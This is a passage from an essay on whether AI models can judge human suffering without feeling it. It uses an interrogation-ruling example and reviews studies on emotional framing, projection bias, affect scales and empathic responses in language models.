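In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) asked three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, whether to treat 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that may burst. Some prompts gave the facts in the patient's own voice, and others added that the patient was anxious about either having treatment or going without it.

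When Narayan and colleagues changed the wording, between 78% and 97% of firm recommendations stayed the same. When the patient expressed anxiety, 18 recommendations moved away from what the hospital's specialists had decided and 10 moved towards it, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude made no firm recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases when the patient feared treatment, compared with four when the patient expressed no emotion. This may not be a mistake, since a patient's fear of surgery is a reason to discuss the options before recommending one.

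These findings weaken the third premise. A model may have no bodily state to project, but irrelevant emotions in its prompt can still affect its judgement. The emotion in these studies belonged to the patient or the narrator, so the effect isn't projection in the usual sense. It could also help someone who is suffering, for example if the fear described in a prisoner's file led a model to take his suffering more seriously.

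A model is easier to check for this kind of influence than a person. Someone can delete the emotional sentence and run the file again, but the official can't judge the same case afresh after a worse night's sleep. But the check needs many runs, because models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% on questions about caution with controlled drugs.

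### Learning from people who were comfortable

People who write about hunger or torture are usually neither hungry nor in danger when they write. If language models learn about suffering from these writers, they may inherit the cold-to-hot empathy gap even though they have no cold state of their own.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of the smoker, that relief is worth 10 to people who are craving a cigarette, and that calm people put it at 6.8. If a fifth of what a model reads comes from people who are craving and the rest from calm people, and the model simply averages the two, its estimate is

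$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 6.8 = 7.44.$$

The model would underestimate craving by about 2.6 points, only a little less than a calm smoker does. Real models don't simply average what they have read, but the example shows that a judge with no feelings of its own to project can still repeat the mistakes people make when they project theirs.

Learning from observers seems to limit how well a system can tell what a person feels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested emotion-recognition models trained on observers' labels against people's reports of their own emotions. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was, and about zero for activation, or how calm or worked up the person felt. Activation is probably closer to what a judge of hot states needs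 to know. Pleasantness scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people spoke about something personally significant, so observers' labels may be a better guide when a speaker has more at stake.

The best reply to this objection is that models also learn from sufferers. Their training text probably includes patients' forums, diaries and the testimony of former prisoners, some of it written by people in pain. A rested official has read much less of this and stays rested while reading it. A user can also give a model more first-hand accounts, or tell it to base its answer on those rather than on what outsiders say.

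An inherited gap might also be easier to correct than a human one, because it wouldn't vary with hunger. GPT-4's typical error against the average of the two pain specialists was 1.20 points. Subtracting 0.77 points from every rating would have reduced that to about 0.9, if the specialists were right. But researchers can make such a correction only if they know the true values, and a correction based on fibromyalgia may not work for sleeplessness.

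Researchers could test whether models inherit the gap by adapting Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's experiment, in which rested people overestimated how willing tired workers would be to continue. If a model given a description of a similar task made the same mistake, that would suggest it had learned the gap from its training text. The task would have to be new, since models may have been trained on the published results.

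### Knowing how strong a feeling is

Even if a model inherited no bias, it would still need to know how bad the second night was. The formula for projection bias implies that a person who projects nothing predicts perfectly, but only because it assumes that the rest of their estimate is the true value. A judge with no state of its own to project would still have to estimate that value.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, give some reason to doubt that models have a stable scale for feelings. They asked ten language models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They described the strength of the ratings with a curve of the form

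$$r = \beta x^{\rho},$$

where $x$ is the amount of money, $\beta$ sets the scale and $\rho$ determines how quickly the rating grows. If $\rho$ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. The usual estimate for people, based on their choices, is about 0.88.

When two of the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, $\rho$ was about 0.16 to 0.20, so doubling the money raised the rating by only 12% to 15%. When the same models rated all the amounts in one prompt, $\rho$ was 0.87 to 0.98, and doubling the money raised the rating by 83% to 97%. The models themselves were the same in both tests, and the single prompt only added other amounts for comparison.

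The official could run into the same problem, though nobody has tested this. If ratings of sleeplessness behaved like ratings of money, a model might rate 48 hours awake as hardly worse than 24 when asked about each separately, but nearly twice as bad when asked about both together.

Most of the models also rated gains as stronger than equal losses, while people in a similar task rated them about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. A judge that rated suffering this way would give it too little weight compared with benefits, such as whatever the interrogators hoped to gain. But Marks and Vollberg asked about the models' own feelings, not what a person would feel, and the difference largely disappeared when the models made choices instead of giving ratings.

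A model could also take the intensity from the sufferer's own report. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. The models' estimates followed that rating so closely that the researchers removed it from the main studies, so that the models would have to form their own estimates. This tendency could help an official who wants to know how much something hurts. Doctors and nurses who knew the shoulder patients' ratings still rated the pain lower, whereas a model that repeats a patient's rating makes no error if that rating is accurate.

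It would also repeat an exaggerated number, or a low one from a patient who doesn't want to complain. A good judge would believe most reports but look for signs that a particular one is misleading. That takes knowledge of people's motives and of how they behave in pain. It doesn't obviously require imagining the pain, although people may do it that way.

### Finding out by going through it

Human judges can learn that they misjudged an experience by going through it themselves. Many of Sayette's calm smokers, for example, raised their price once they felt the craving. The official could likewise stay up for two nights and discover that he had been wrong. A model can't do this and depends entirely on what others tell it.

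This advantage is real, but officials seldom use it, because they don't usually try an interrogation method before ruling on it. Even officials who tried one might lose the advantage once they were comfortable again, as people seemed to within ten minutes of feeling ice water.

People can also correct a mistaken estimate without going through the experience themselves. Agents in one of the mug studies learned the owners' prices just from the results of their offers. A model could learn in a similar way from a large set of ratings that people gave while in pain or short of sleep. For common conditions, these ratings could cover far more experience than any one person has.

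But if interrogators invent a method that nobody has described, there are no reports for a model to learn from. A person can hold an awkward position for ten minutes and notice that the pain moves from the shoulders to the back, which may be enough to show that several hours would cause severe pain. The model can only compare the method with ones people have written about. The patients who can't feel pain were in much the same position when they had to judge unfamiliar accidents.

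### Concern without feeling

Imagining someone's pain may also make people care about that person, as it did in Batson's experiments, even when it misleads them about how much the pain hurts. A comfortable official who pictures a prisoner's suffering might underestimate it but still be moved enough to send for a doctor. If a model has no feelings, reading about the prisoner can't move it in this way.

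Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding another person's feelings, from *affective empathy*, which is responding to them emotionally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of AI increasingly score the two separately. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) found that language models did well on standard psychological tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly lower than people on affective empathy. The second result is hard to interpret because when a model says it isn't upset by others' distress, its answer may be accurate or only typical.

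Models can write as if they cared. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three language models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Independent raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. These ratings measure how caring the replies seemed to readers. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) found that a model instructed to sound particularly human wrote in a simple, informal style and referred to itself more. A model's empathic tone is poor evidence of concern if the model can produce that tone on request.

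People's words aren't very good evidence of how much empathy they feel, either. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 participants tried to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it, and feedback from an AI coach made them significantly better at expressing it. Someone who reads only the words could therefore mistake a concerned person for an indifferent one.

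The weight a judge gives to suffering when it conflicts with something else matters more than whether the judge feels anything. An official shows concern for a prisoner by stopping an interrogation that his superiors want to continue. A model's developers could train it to recommend the same thing, and its ruling would then protect the prisoner whether or not it felt anything. Similarly, a legal ban on keeping prisoners awake for more than a day can protect them even from an indifferent guard, since he can follow it without caring about them.

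This reply is strongest when somebody has foreseen the situation. Concern also makes people notice things that no rule mentions, such as a prisoner who has stopped asking for water. A model might learn to look for such signs too, but a kindly worded answer doesn't show whether it has. To test that, researchers would need cases in which the instructions favour the interrogators and the sign of suffering is easy to miss.

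### Whether a judge needs to feel in order to have standing

An accurate and caring judge may still have no right to decide. A prisoner's sister might know better than anyone how badly he is suffering, but she can't rule on his case because she isn't impartial. Some people who object to AI judges by saying that a machine can't understand probably mean that it has no right to judge.

Some researchers hold that empathy without feeling is deficient in principle. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* cites one paper titled "AI will never convey the essence of human empathy" and another on why AI can't replace human empathy in healthcare. Some evidence suggests that people want more than the right words. Kumar and colleagues note that people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from AI than when they believe a comparable one came from a person. A prisoner might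 likewise want to tell his story to someone who has been tired and afraid, even if the ruling would be the same.

Others think that understanding without feeling can be enough for many purposes. Williams and Rosman see strong potential for AI companionship and emotional support despite the models' low scores for affective empathy. Schlegel and colleagues consider the debate over whether ChatGPT can truly convey empathy important, but think the more fundamental question is whether its answers reflect accurate reasoning about emotions. They treat such reasoning as necessary for people to regard an AI as empathic, which is a weaker claim than saying it is sufficient.

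These views conflict less than they seem to, because comforting someone and ruling on a case are different tasks. If a grieving person wants company from someone who shares the grief, a model that feels nothing can't provide it, however well it writes. An official who asks how severe the second night was wants a correct answer, so the judge's capacity to feel matters only if it makes the answer more accurate or the judge more careful.

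*Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (2024) connects empathy with a person's claim to have their case treated as different. Suppose most people can bear 30 hours without sleep fairly well, but a prisoner says he can't because his abusive father kept him awake as a child. An official might try to imagine what those hours would be like for him. A model that has learned from thousands of other cases might give too much weight to what most people can bear.

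This is a reasonable worry, but it also applies to officials, who rely on generalisations and may not believe the prisoner. Researchers could test whether models take proper account of unusual details by adding the childhood abuse to otherwise identical files. If a model responded to it as well as a careful official does, the remaining objection would be that the prisoner deserves consideration from another person.

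That may be true, but sharing his experience can't be the reason. A person born unable to feel pain could serve on a jury in an assault case, and few people would call the verdict illegitimate for that reason. We accept the juror partly because she belongs to the same community, lives under the same law and has to answer for a corrupt verdict. The rested official has standing for similar reasons, although he can't feel the second night either. A prisoner can appeal against the official's ruling and demand that he explain it. If a model made the ruling and nobody had to answer for it, the prisoner would have good grounds to object even if the model's estimate of his suffering was exactly right.
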